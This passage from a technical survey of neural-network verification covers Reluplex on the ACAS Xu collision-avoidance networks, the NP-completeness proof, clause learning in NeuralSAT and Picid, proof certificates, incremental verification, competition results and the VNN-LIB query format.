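The strict inequality matters here because y ≥ 1 has the solutions x = 1 and x = −1. Katz and colleagues describe a version of simplex that supports only ≤, ≥ and =, although they note that extensions handle strict inequalities. Without such an extension, an engineer would have to check a condition such as y ≥ 1.001 and accept a proof that y is below 1.001 rather than at most 1. In condition 5, replacing < with ≤ would count a tie between two advisories as a violation.

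### How Reluplex works

With 300 ReLUs, the table would have 2^300 rows, about 2 × 10^90. A general SMT solver that encodes each ReLU as an "or" may have to work through a large share of them. Reluplex, whose name combines "ReLU" and "simplex", delays choosing phases for as long as possible. It gives each ReLU a variable b for its input and a variable h for its output, and treats "h = ReLU(b)" as a new kind of atom that the theory solver handles directly. The network can then be written as literals joined by "and".

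Simplex lets variables break their bounds temporarily and repairs one violation at a time. Reluplex also lets b and h disagree temporarily. Katz and colleagues demonstrate it on a network with the same equations as the one above, written with a pair for each ReLU:

b1 = x  
b2 = −x  
y = h1 + h2

Their query asks for an x between 0 and 1 that gives a y between 0.5 and 1. The search takes four steps:

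1. All variables start at 0. This puts y below its lower bound, so the algorithm raises y to 0.5 and raises h1 to 0.5 to keep the third equation true.
2. All bounds now hold, but h1 is 0.5 while b1 is still 0, so this pair violates the ReLU. The algorithm raises b1 to 0.5.
3. The equation b1 = x now requires x to be 0.5 as well.
4. The equation b2 = −x requires b2 to be −0.5. The ReLU of −0.5 is 0, which is already the value of h2, so everything holds.

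The answer is "satisfiable", with x = 0.5, and the algorithm never had to guess a phase.

Repairs don't always converge like this, because fixing a pair can break a bound, and fixing the bound can break the pair again. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair, and after the fifth it splits the search into two cases, one for each phase. It tries the second case only if the first leads to a contradiction. Katz and colleagues chose the limit of five by experiment. Any fixed limit guarantees that the search ends, provided that simplex picks its variables in a suitable order.

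Bound tightening avoids many of these splits. From an equation such as y = 2p − 3q, the algorithm calculates an upper bound for y as twice the upper bound of p minus three times the lower bound of q. If the new bounds show that the b of some pair is always positive or always negative, the algorithm can fix that pair's phase without a split.

Both techniques are needed for the hand-checked condition, y at most 1 for x between −1 and 1. Bound tightening alone shows that h1 and h2 are each at most 1, and so only that y is at most 2, because it ignores that h1 and h2 depend on the same x and cannot both be large. Splitting on the first ReLU accounts for this dependence. If it is active, x is at least 0, so b2 is at most 0, h2 is 0 and y is at most 1. If it is inactive, x is at most 0, so h1 is 0 and y equals h2, which is at most 1. In each case the bounds determine whether the second ReLU is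 active, so two cases replace the four rows of the table. On the much larger ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues also often found that after splits on about 10% of the ReLUs, bound tightening determined the states of all the others.

When the bounds contradict each other, the algorithm jumps back to the split that caused the contradiction, as a CDCL solver does.

Katz and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete in exact arithmetic. Their program uses floating-point numbers instead, since exact fractions are usually at least ten times slower and a large network can require millions of steps. Simplex rearranges its equations in steps called pivots. Every 5,000 pivots, the program measures the accumulated rounding error and, if it exceeds 10^−6, recalculates the equations from the original ones. Most of the experiments needed at most two recalculations. Katz and colleagues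 acknowledge that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness, so the program's proofs are valid only if rounding did not affect the result. A counterexample is easier to trust because it can be checked by running the network on it.

### Comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers, CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat, and with Gurobi, a solver for linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. The SMT solvers received each ReLU as an if-then-else expression. For Gurobi, the team turned the choice of phase into arithmetic. A ReLU with input x and output y gets two extra variables, on and off, each of which is 0 or 1, and M is a very large constant:

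on + off = 1  
y ≥ 0, y ≤ M·on and x ≤ M·on  
−M·off ≤ x − y ≤ M·off

If on is 1, the last line forces y = x and the other limits are too loose to matter. If off is 1, the second line forces y = 0 and x ≤ 0. The formula no longer contains an "or", but the solver still has to choose between two values for each ReLU.

The test consisted of eight simple queries on two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per query. Each query asked whether one score could reach a given value, and all eight were satisfiable.

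| Solver | Solved | Time per solved query |
|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Z3 | 0 of 8 | – |
| Yices | 2 of 8 | 1 and 37 seconds |
| MathSat | 2 of 8 | 2,040 and 9,780 seconds |
| Gurobi | 3 of 8 | 1 second |
| Reluplex | 8 of 8 | 2 to 93 seconds |

Gurobi's logs show that it was fast when it could avoid splitting into cases and otherwise ran out of time. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to their exact arithmetic and lack of direct support for ReLUs. The comparison is small, and since every query had a solution, it doesn't measure how fast the tools can prove a condition. But the general solvers failed on queries far easier than the ten conditions, so they would probably have failed on those too.

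### Proofs, counterexamples and timeouts

The ten conditions apply to different numbers of networks, which makes 171 checks in total. Reluplex proved the condition in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in five.

| Condition | Result | Total time for solved checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant and much slower intruder: c is at most 1500 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
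| 2. Same situation: c is never the highest score | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder ahead, flying towards the aircraft: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 7.8 hours |
| 4. Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | proved | 5.4 hours |
| 6. Intruder far away, to the side or behind: "clear of conflict" | proved | 50 hours |
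| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left: "clear of conflict" or weak left | violated | 11 hours |
| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right: strong left | proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away, previous advisory strong left: "clear of conflict" | proved | 5.5 hours |

The proofs needed far fewer splits than the worst case. For condition 3, Reluplex made about 1,240 splits per network. Condition 6 took 548,496 splits on one network, but no branch of the search split on more than 50 of the 300 ReLUs.

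The violations of condition 2 led the team to reconsider the condition rather than the networks. The condition covers only networks whose previous advisory was something other than "clear of conflict", and these are strongly biased towards repeating the previous one, even if the intruder is far away. Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour was later judged acceptable. Their explanation shows why "clear of conflict" may not rank first, but less clearly why it should rank last of the five advisories, behind turns in the opposite direction.

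The counterexample to condition 8 revealed a real fault, since the network disagreed with the lookup table on that input. Simulations had already shown a discrepancy of this kind, and the team planned to remove it by retraining the network, which would then need new proofs. Condition 8 also shows how much careful rewriting can simplify a check. It permits two advisories, so a counterexample must have some score below c and some score below wl. Expanding this mechanically gives 4 × 4 = 16 alternatives, but three are enough, because if neither permitted advisory has the lowest score, one of the other three scores must be below both.

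The time also depends heavily on the size of the input region. A network is locally robust at a point if its advisory stays the same when each input moves by at most δ. The team checked this at five points in the input space of one network. For one point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds, about four hours, with δ = 0.1. For another, Reluplex proved robustness for δ = 0.025 but found an input with a different advisory for δ = 0.05.

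Global robustness requires that any two nearby inputs get similar scores. The query contains two copies of the network, which doubles the number of ReLUs, and the inputs are not confined to a small region. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

### Why the problem is NP-complete

To show that no method is likely to be fast on every network, Katz and colleagues turn SAT formulas into networks. They start from a CNF formula with three literals per clause. Each variable becomes an input that is 1 for true and 0 for false, and "not p" becomes 1 − p. A clause whose literals have the values q1, q2 and q3 becomes

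y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3)

If all three literals are 0, y is 1 − 1 = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU receives zero or a negative number, so y is 1. The last node adds the outputs of all n clauses, and the query is whether some input makes the sum n. Such an input exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so a fast method for answering such queries on all ReLU networks would also be a fast method for SAT.

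This version assumes that the inputs are 0 or 1, but a query with linear constraints can only limit them to the range from 0 to 1. Setting every input to 0.5 would then satisfy every clause, even in a contradictory formula. The construction therefore needs another output for each input x, with a very small number ε:

e = ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

This output, e, is 0 for x in the middle of the range and rises to ε at both ends. Requiring e ≥ ε/2 keeps x within ε/2 of 0 or 1. The 2017 paper requires only that e lie between 0 and ε, which allows x = 0.5, so the proof needs the stricter condition e ≥ ε/2. Because x may still not be exactly 0 or 1, the clause outputs vary slightly, and the query has to allow their sum to be just below n.

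Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester has used this idea to create a test for verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe his set of 100 networks built from random SAT formulas, half of which are satisfiable. The correct answer for each network is known in advance, so a wrong answer from a verifier reveals a bug in it.

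NP-completeness also requires that a proposed solution be quick to check. Checking one only takes running the network on the input, but the inputs are real numbers, which can have endlessly many digits. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, point out that the argument needs a bound on the length of these numbers. The expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), proves the missing bound directly and extends the result to all piecewise linear activation functions, those made up of straight pieces. Such a bound exists because once the phases are fixed, only linear inequalities remain, and if these have a solution, they have one in fractions of moderate length.

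Sälzer and Lange also show that the problem is already hard for networks with a single layer, for simple conditions, and under minimal requirements on the weights and biases. Using shallower networks or simpler conditions therefore does not avoid this difficulty in general.

The result implies that any complete verifier will be slow on some family of networks, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm. It doesn't imply that a particular network with 300 ReLUs is hard to verify. It also doesn't apply to a verifier that may return "unknown", since such a verifier can be fast by returning "unknown" on hard problems.

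The proof above also uses one input for each variable of the formula, but an ACAS Xu network has only five inputs. Each ReLU in the first hidden layer changes phase along a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space. The 50 boundaries divide that space into at most 2,369,936 regions, so at most that many of the layer's 2^50 phase combinations can occur. Repeating the argument for all six layers gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10^38 combinations for the whole network, which is far too many to list but a tiny fraction of 2^300.

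### ACAS Xu in the 2026 competition

The 2026 competition still used the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. Ladner and colleagues count 186 checks, covering conditions 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and conditions 5 to 10 on one network each, so the whole set takes at most six hours. In 2017, Reluplex needed about 244 hours for the 166 checks it solved. A verifier that solves the whole set within the limit is therefore at least 40 times as fast, even though the 244 hours exclude five checks on which Reluplex timed out. Some of this gain comes from hardware, since the organisers let each team choose between a machine with 64 virtual processors and machines with a graphics processor.

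The competition has 15 more checks than the original study because it applies conditions 2, 3 and 4 to networks that Katz and colleagues left out. These include the networks for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the loss of vertical separation is at least 60 seconds away. Letting the aircraft keep its course may well be sensible in those cases, so a counterexample isn't necessarily a fault. This doesn't matter for the competition, which gives a tool ten points for either a correct proof or a correct counterexample.

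The highest-ranked tools of 2026 rely mainly on calculating bounds, which Reluplex used to assist the simplex method. They pass bounds for a whole region of inputs through the network on a graphics processor, and if the resulting bounds are too loose, they split the problem and calculate again. Some tools split the input region instead of the ReLU phases. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, can do this for small networks and splits on ReLUs for larger ones. Cutting the region into smaller boxes is practical with ACAS Xu's five inputs, but an image classifier has thousands of inputs, which would be too many directions to cut.

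Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University consider many established test sets either too easy or too hard for modern verifiers, and they use ACAS Xu as one of four sources for a new set. Their program, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more ReLUs whose phase the bounds cannot determine. The conditions and advisories stay the same, but the check becomes harder, so its difficulty depends partly on how the network represents its function.

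## NeuralSAT and Picid: clause learning applied to neural networks

Reluplex leaves the choice of ReLU phases to its theory solver. Duong and colleagues argue that this design gives up several techniques that make SAT solvers fast, especially clause learning and restarts. Their verifier, NeuralSAT, instead chooses phases with a SAT-style search that records failed combinations of phases as clauses. Picid, a newer verifier, uses an existing SAT solver for the search and also writes a proof that other programs can check.

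### One true/false variable for each ReLU

Both tools create a Boolean variable for each ReLU, which is true if the ReLU is active. The search then follows DPLL(T). It picks a phase, active or inactive, for ReLUs, and the theory solver checks whether any allowed input with these phases breaks the condition. If none does, the search learns a clause that rules out the combination of phases responsible.

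How much such a clause saves depends on which phases it mentions. The small network from the previous section computes y from an input x between −1 and 1, and the condition is that y is at most 1. Suppose the network has another input z, also between −1 and 1, and a third ReLU that does not affect y:

h1 = ReLU(x)  
h2 = ReLU(−x)  
h3 = ReLU(z)  
y = h1 + h2 + 0·h3

Let A1 stand for "h1 is active" and A3 for "h3 is active". The query is whether y > 1 is possible. Suppose the search tries setting A3 to true and then A1. Then x is at least 0, so h2 is 0 and y equals x. Since x is at most 1, this contradicts y > 1.

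A search without clause learning tries "not A1" next, where y equals −x and is again at most 1. It then changes its first guess to "not A3" and repeats both checks, for a total of four. Learning the clause (not A3 or not A1), which negates both guesses, would not reduce that number, because once A3 is false the clause is satisfied and no longer restricts A1.

But the contradiction came from x ≥ 0, which follows from A1 alone, so the shorter clause (not A1) is also valid. It has a single literal, so the solver undoes both guesses and sets A1 to false. The theory solver then finds the contradiction for negative x. Since there is no guess left to undo, the query is unsatisfiable, after two checks instead of four. If the search had guessed the phases of ten irrelevant ReLUs first, it would still need only two checks, instead of 2,048.

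In this example, a verifier could delete h3 in advance because its weight is zero. In a trained network, nearly every ReLU has some influence on the output, so the verifier can't delete them this way. But many ReLUs are not needed for a particular contradiction, and a short clause leaves those out.

### NeuralSAT

NeuralSAT's initial formula has one clause for each ReLU, "active or not active", which is always true. At the start, the search therefore knows nothing about how the phases depend on each other, and all such information has to come from the theory solver. For each partial choice of phases, the theory solver works in three stages:

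1. It replaces each ReLU whose phase is known with linear constraints, leaves out the others, and uses linear programming to check whether the constraints have a solution. If they don't, the search has reached a dead end. If they do and every phase is known, the solution is a counterexample.
2. Otherwise, it narrows the input ranges and calculates bounds for every neuron. For this it uses abstraction, which encloses the bent graph of each undecided ReLU in a region with straight edges. If the bounds on the outputs exclude a violation of the condition, this is also a dead end.
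3. It looks for undecided ReLUs whose phase follows from the new bounds, as Reluplex does.

Duong and colleagues note that SMT researchers consider it inefficient to look for every implied phase this way, but in NeuralSAT it added only about 4% to the running time on average.

They demonstrate the search on a network with two inputs, x1 from −1 to 1 and x2 from −2 to 2. In slightly different notation, it is

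p = ReLU(−0.5x1 + 0.5x2 + 1)  
q = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)  
y = q − p − 1

The condition is y ≤ 0, so the query contains its negation, y > 0. The first bounds show only that y is at most 1. NeuralSAT guesses that q is inactive, which gives y = −p − 1. This is at most −1, which contradicts y > 0, so NeuralSAT learns that q is active. Then x1 + x2 is above 1 and the input of p is at least 0.5, so p must be active as well. With both active, y = 1.5x1 + 0.5x2 − 3, which is at most −0.5. The query is therefore unsatisfiable, and the search needed only one guess.

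On harder problems, an unlucky early guess can keep the search in an unproductive region for a long time. NeuralSAT therefore restarts after 300 partial assignments or 50 seconds. It keeps the learned clauses but tries the ReLUs in a different order.

### Measuring the effect of learned clauses

Duong and colleagues tested the restarts on 60 hard problems. They created the problems by varying the architecture of an image classifier, then removed any that two leading verifiers could solve within 20 seconds. NeuralSAT proved 58 of the 60 conditions with up to three restarts, compared with 38 without restarts. The median number of guesses fell by 9%.

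Both versions of NeuralSAT learned clauses, so the 53% measures the effect of adding restarts to clause learning, not the effect of clause learning alone. Duong and colleagues argue that the two should be used together because a restart without learned clauses would only repeat the search with a different random seed. This is plausible, but a different order of guesses is sometimes enough to solve a problem. Testing a version that deletes its learned clauses at every restart would have separated the two effects.

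Their comparison with Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, leaves a similar doubt. Marabou also calculates bounds but doesn't learn clauses. On small networks, the 2021 version of Marabou solved about as many checks as NeuralSAT. Both solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu checks. Of 90 checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits, Marabou solved 55 and NeuralSAT 57. Marabou could not handle the larger image classifiers, while NeuralSAT solved 306 of 407 checks on them.

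Duong and colleagues take this as evidence for clause learning. But α,β-CROWN, which splits on phases without learning clauses, solved 585 checks in the same experiment, compared with NeuralSAT's 547. Both tools calculate bounds with the same library, which can run on a graphics processor. The bounds probably explain more of NeuralSAT's lead over Marabou than the clauses do.

In *NeuralSAT*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer describe a later version of the tool that explores both phases of a ReLU in parallel and shares learned clauses between the branches. It also solves small optimisation problems to find ReLUs that never change phase. But the largest recent gains came from a way of calculating bounds that uses less memory. It raised the share of solved checks from 64.5% to 76.5% on one set of image classifiers with many output classes, and from 72.5% to 91.0% on another.

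### Picid: reading the clause off a proof

*Picid* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou as the theory solver with CaDiCaL as the SAT solver. NeuralSAT, DeepCDCL (a verifier from 2024) and Planet (one of the earliest neural-network verifiers) had already used this kind of search. According to Isac and colleagues, these earlier tools either learned clauses naively or ran a solver again after each dead end to shorten the clause. Picid avoids the extra runs by using the proof Marabou already produces for each dead end to identify which phases matter.

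The proof relies on Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear constraints. Each of the network's equations can be written as a linear combination of variables that equals 0. If the equations have no solution within the variables' bounds, then some weighted sum of these combinations cannot equal 0 within those bounds. The list of weights is the proof, and checking it takes only arithmetic.

In the network with the irrelevant ReLU, the search has guessed A3 and A1. Two equations are then enough for a proof:

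h1 + h2 − y = 0  
x − h1 = 0

Their sum is x + h2 − y = 0. But x is at most 1, h2 is at most 0 and y is above 1, so the left side is always below 0.

Picid now traces each bound and equation in the proof back to its source. The limits on x and y are part of the query. A1 implies x ≥ 0, which in turn implies h2 ≤ 0, and A1 also implies the equation x − h1 = 0. Neither z nor h3 appears in the sum, so the trace never reaches A3, and the learned clause is (not A1).

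On larger networks, a bound may depend on other derived bounds. Picid traces these back until only the query and guesses remain, removing derived bounds that the proof doesn't need. The clause consists of the negations of the remaining guesses.

Picid can use several processor cores by dividing a query into smaller ones and putting them in a queue. Each worker takes a query from the queue and solves it with its own SAT solver and theory solver. A counterexample from any worker settles the original query, but an "unsatisfiable" result requires all of them to finish. The workers do not share learned clauses, so several may have to find the same conflict separately.

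Isac and colleagues compared Picid with the version of Marabou that produces proofs. The time limit per query was 90 minutes for ACAS Xu and the digit classifiers and 30 minutes for the rest. The table gives the number of conditions proved, then of counterexamples.

| Networks | Queries | Marabou | Picid, 1 core | Picid, 16 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 180 | 84 / 40 | 98 / 41 | 109 / 45 |
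| Safety certificates for control tasks | 20 | 8 / 10 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 9 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 204 / 576 | 249 / 626 | 267 / 635 |
| Digit classifiers | 540 | 166 / 37 | 212 / 30 | 200 / 63 |

On one core, Picid's average time for unsatisfiable queries was 2.5 to 6 times shorter than Marabou's. For satisfiable queries, Picid ran at about half to four times Marabou's speed. This difference is expected because proving a condition requires ruling out every combination of phases, so every branch that a clause removes saves work. A search for a counterexample may end early with a lucky guess.

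The comparison between Picid and Marabou is better evidence for clause learning than NeuralSAT's results, because the two tools share most of their theory solver. It still doesn't isolate the effect of clause learning, because Picid also uses a scoring rule from SAT solvers to help decide which phase to guess next.

### Proofs that another program can check

An "unsatisfiable" answer is harder to trust than a counterexample, because a bug or accumulated rounding errors in the verifier could have hidden a violation. For most of these answers, Picid therefore writes a proof certificate, a file that lists the steps of the proof in Alethe, a standard format for SMT proofs. Queries settled during preprocessing get no certificate.

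The certificate combines the SAT solver's logical steps with the theory solver's arithmetic steps. The logical steps derive new clauses from old ones, as in the CDCL example in the first section. The arithmetic steps contain the multipliers from Farkas' lemma. An independent program, Carcara, checks the file and repeats the arithmetic with exact numbers. If Picid cannot produce a valid proof for a dead end, it marks the gap as a hole, so engineers know where to look for a possible error.

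For the single-core version, Carcara finished checking 514 certificates. It accepted 510 completely, found holes in three and rejected one, a success rate of 99.2%, slightly below the "over 99.9%" that Isac and colleagues state. In one serious failure, Picid returned "unsatisfiable" for a control task on which Marabou found a counterexample. The certificate had holes corresponding to the parts of the search where the mistake could have happened, so an engineer who waited for the checker's result would not have accepted the answer.

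The checker, Carcara, could also contain bugs, since it hasn't been formally proved correct. Marabou's proofs have a formally verified checker, written in the Imandra proof system, but it doesn't support some basic optimisations and so works only for small networks. NeuralSAT can also produce proofs, but they contain less detail, and the checker has to solve optimisation problems to fill in the missing steps. Because NeuralSAT leaves this work to the checker, Isac and colleagues expect it to be faster than Picid, but technical problems kept them from comparing the two.

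Certificates take a lot of time. With 16 cores and a limit of 90 minutes, Picid solved 154 of its 180 ACAS Xu queries. Duong and colleagues report that NeuralSAT, running without certificates on a computer with a graphics processor, solved all 186 of its ACAS Xu checks within 500 seconds each. For an aircraft controller, the extra time may be worth it, since engineers have to repeat the check only when the network or the condition changes.

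### Reusing conflicts when a query is narrowed

Engineers often run a series of similar queries on one network, for example to find how far an input can move before the network's decision changes. Most verifiers start each query from scratch. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) extends Marabou to keep its conflicts, the combinations of phases it has ruled out, and pass them to later queries as clauses for CaDiCaL.

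This is sound if the later query is narrower, meaning that it concerns the same network and allows no inputs or outputs that the earlier query excluded. Any solution to the narrower query also solves the earlier one with the same phases, so a combination of phases that was impossible in the earlier query is still impossible in the narrower one.

In the small network, the clause (not A1) remains valid if x is limited to values between −0.5 and 1, or if the query asks for y > 1.2 instead of y > 1. It is no longer valid if x can go up to 2, because x = 1.5 makes h1 active and gives y = 1.5. Keeping the clause would make the solver miss this counterexample.

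The order of the queries therefore matters. Elsaleh and colleagues use a binary search to find the largest safe distance around an input, and each query inherits conflicts only from queries with a larger distance. After a proof, the search moves to larger distances, where the conflicts from that proof may not hold, so the reusable conflicts come from queries that ended with a counterexample or ran out of time.

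For a digit classifier with two layers of 256 ReLUs, reusing conflicts reduced the average time from 316 to 234 seconds. The search finished on 185 of 1,000 inputs, up from 160.

Dividing the input region gives a better order, because each part is narrower than the whole. Elsaleh and colleagues tested this on 491 queries about a spacecraft-docking controller. Whenever Marabou timed out, the program halved the input region and passed all conflicts to both halves. The average time fell from 84 to 44 seconds, a speedup of 1.92.

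In a third test, the program searched for the smallest set of pixels that determines how a network classifies a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced reusable conflicts. For those images, the average set shrank only from 849 to 844 pixels, although the program reached small sets sooner.

The stored conflicts rarely had an effect. In the digit test, the program recorded an average of 107 conflicts per task, but these closed a branch or determined a phase only about eight times. In the traffic-sign test, the figures were 92 and about two. One likely cause is that the program stores the entire list of guesses that led to a dead end, as in the clause (not A3 or not A1), without removing the irrelevant ones. Even a few effects can save a lot of time early in the search, when closing one branch may eliminate thousands of later branches.

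### Branch and bound without a SAT solver

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound, which needs no SAT solver. They calculate bounds and split the problem when the bounds are too loose. α,β-CROWN can split on the phase of a ReLU or on the input region. It discards every part whose bounds rule out a violation and splits the rest again.

The "α" in the name refers to a step that tightens the bounds of all layers by gradient ascent, a numerical optimisation method. The "β" refers to a step that tightens them by accounting for the phases that earlier splits fixed. The parts in branch and bound are independent, so a graphics processor can calculate the bounds for many of them at the same time. In a search with clause learning, by contrast, the next guess depends on what the solver learned from the last one.

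α,β-CROWN does use a relative of learned clauses. It includes a method called BICCOS, which derives additional linear constraints from the branches it has already searched. Suppose two ReLUs cannot both be active, and the variables a1 and a2 are 1 for "active" and 0 for "inactive". The clause (not A1 or not A2) then becomes

a1 + a2 ≤ 1

Bound calculations usually let a1 and a2 take any value between 0 and 1 until the search fixes the phases. The inequality can therefore tighten the bounds before either phase is fixed, whereas the clause has no effect until one phase is fixed.

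The two designs competed directly in 2025. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 16 sets of networks, each worth up to 100 points. The organisers calculated the scores twice because rounding can make a counterexample valid on one computer and not on another. The strict score requires a counterexample to break the condition on the organisers' own computer, while the tolerant score allows a deviation of 10^−6.

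| Tool | Strict score | Tolerant score | Checks solved (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 2,575 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 2,437 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 2,092 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 1,872 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 1,101 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,439 |

NeuralSAT came second both times, ahead of several branch-and-bound tools, so a search with learned clauses can compete with them. Errors caused part of its gap to first place. A wrong answer carries a 150-point penalty, and NeuralSAT had five wrong answers or missing counterexamples under the strict rule and 17 under the tolerant one, while α,β-CROWN had none.

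Tuning also affects such comparisons. When Duong and colleagues repeated the 2024 competition themselves, α,β-CROWN solved 2,280 checks and NeuralSAT solved 2,277. The developers of α,β-CROWN had adjusted about ten settings for each set of networks, whereas NeuralSAT used the same settings throughout. With its default settings, α,β-CROWN solved only 113 of the 186 ACAS Xu checks.

The networks in the 2025 competition ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The smallest networks encoded SAT formulas, and the largest was an image classifier with about 150,000 inputs. Most of the control networks were far smaller than that: about 13,000 parameters for ACAS Xu, 1,000 to 4,000 for a set of safety certificates, and 275 for a flight-stability problem.

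However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a check is. Some conditions for the largest network allow only one pixel to change. The safety certificates have two to six inputs, but their conditions must hold for every state in the allowed range. Picid gave its wrong answer on this set of problems.

### Why learned clauses help less than in hardware verification

SAT solvers with clause learning are a standard tool for checking digital circuits. The measured gains from clause learning are more modest on neural networks, and the most successful verifier does not use a SAT solver. None of these experiments included circuits, so the explanation for the difference has to come from how the tools work.

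A SAT solver can deduce much more from a circuit's clauses than from NeuralSAT's initial clauses. Each AND gate adds three clauses, as in Tseitin's transformation, and guessing one signal can determine hundreds of others through these clauses. When a conflict occurs, the solver can extract a useful new clause from the long chain of deductions that led to it. NeuralSAT's initial clauses only require each ReLU to be active or inactive, so the SAT solver can't deduce one ReLU's phase from another's until the theory solver has run.

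A SAT solver can follow the consequences of a guess in a circuit within microseconds, and it may learn thousands of clauses per second. A neural-network verifier has to calculate bounds for the whole network or solve a linear program at each step, which takes much longer. The digit test of Elsaleh and colleagues had about a hundred conflicts per task, which is very few for SAT solving.

The clauses also tend to exclude few assignments. In a fully connected network, each neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer, so a contradiction at the output can involve phases throughout the network. A conflict in a circuit may involve only a small part of it, because a gate usually has only a few inputs.

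Duong and colleagues see the effect of clause length more optimistically. In their largest network, with 62,464 neurons, the average learned clause had 16 literals, and a clause of that length excludes 2^62,448 combinations of phases. Although this number is enormous, it is only one in every 2^16, or 65,536, combinations, and a 16-literal clause would exclude the same share in a network of any size. Many of the excluded combinations could not occur anyway, because no input produces them.

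Good bounds reduce how much search clause learning can save. Before each guess, NeuralSAT estimates how much fixing each phase would improve the bounds on the output. In the small network with three ReLUs, the initial bounds show only that y is at most 2. Fixing the phase of h3 doesn't change this bound, but fixing the phase of h1 lowers it to 1 whichever phase is chosen. A verifier that makes this estimate would choose h1 first and finish after two checks without learning any clauses. Clause learning saved half the search in the earlier example only because the solver had started with a poor guess.

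Many competition problems are also solved before learned clauses can help. Duong and colleagues cite the organisers' observation that verifiers can settle many of them in a few seconds with a quick search for counterexamples or a single calculation of bounds. Clause learning could help more on problems that require thousands of splits, especially if the clauses are short. Elsaleh and colleagues leave shortening their conflicts to future work. Picid's proof tracing could produce shorter ones, and combining the two tools should be feasible because both build on Marabou and CaDiCaL.

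## VNN-LIB: what a condition on a network can and cannot say

NeuralSAT, PyRAT and α,β-CROWN search differently, but in the annual competition they all read the same two files. One contains the trained network in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), a format that common machine-learning libraries can export. The other contains the query in VNN-LIB, a small language modelled on SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the grammar and meaning of version 2.0, which followed in 2026. If a condition cannot be written in VNN-LIB, these verifiers cannot check it without a workaround.

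### A query written out

The first section proved a braking rule for a network with two ReLUs, which reads the closing speed v and the gap d and computes a brake demand u:

h1 = ReLU(v − 4)  
h2 = ReLU(d − 15)  
u = h1 − 0.1·h2

In VNN-LIB 2.0, the query for this rule looks as follows, apart from an opening line with the version number:

```
(declare-network brake
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output U float32 [1]))

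(assert (and (> X[0] 5.0) (<= X[0] 40.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (< X[1] 20.0)))
(assert (<= U[0] 0.0))
```

The first three lines declare a network with two inputs and one output, all of them 32-bit floating-point numbers. X[0] is v and X[1] is d. Operators come before their operands, so (> X[0] 5.0) means v > 5. Together, the assertions describe a car that is closing fast on a near obstacle and not braking. The solver reads the weights from the ONNX file and returns either "unsatisfiable" or values of X that meet all three assertions. Roy and colleagues keep the network out of the query so that engineers check the file they deploy and not a translated copy.

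The grammar has "and" and "or" but no "not", so whoever writes a query has to negate the condition by hand and flip the comparisons, as in the first section.

Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, so every team wrote its own parser, and according to Ladner and colleagues the tools ended up accepting slightly different dialects. It was also unclear whether the output constraints described safe outputs or violations. The competition treats them as the definition of a counterexample, while Demarchi and colleagues describe them as the safe zone. Their example is a cruise-control network whose acceleration should stay between −3 and 1. A competition tool given this range would look for an input that produces a permitted acceleration, find one at once and report a violation.

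VNN-LIB 2.0 defines the mathematical problem that each query stands for. Roy and colleagues also wrote the definition in Agda, a proof assistant, to check that its parts fit together. ONNX is less precise. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ONNX documentation explains convolution, the main operation in image networks, in a single vague sentence. Roy and colleagues therefore list what VNN-LIB needs from a network format, such as its number types and the function that each network computes, and leave the details to the format. This means that new ONNX releases don't require a new version of VNN-LIB, but the full meaning of a query still depends on a precise definition of the network format, which ONNX lacks.

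### Internal variables, copies and retrained networks

Version 1.0 allowed one network with one input array and one output array. Version 2.0 allows several of each, for a network that reads both a camera image and a list of sensor values, say. It also gives access to the values inside a network. If the ONNX file calls the output of the two ReLUs "relu_out", the declaration of the brake network can include the line

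```
(declare-hidden H float32 [2] "relu_out")
```

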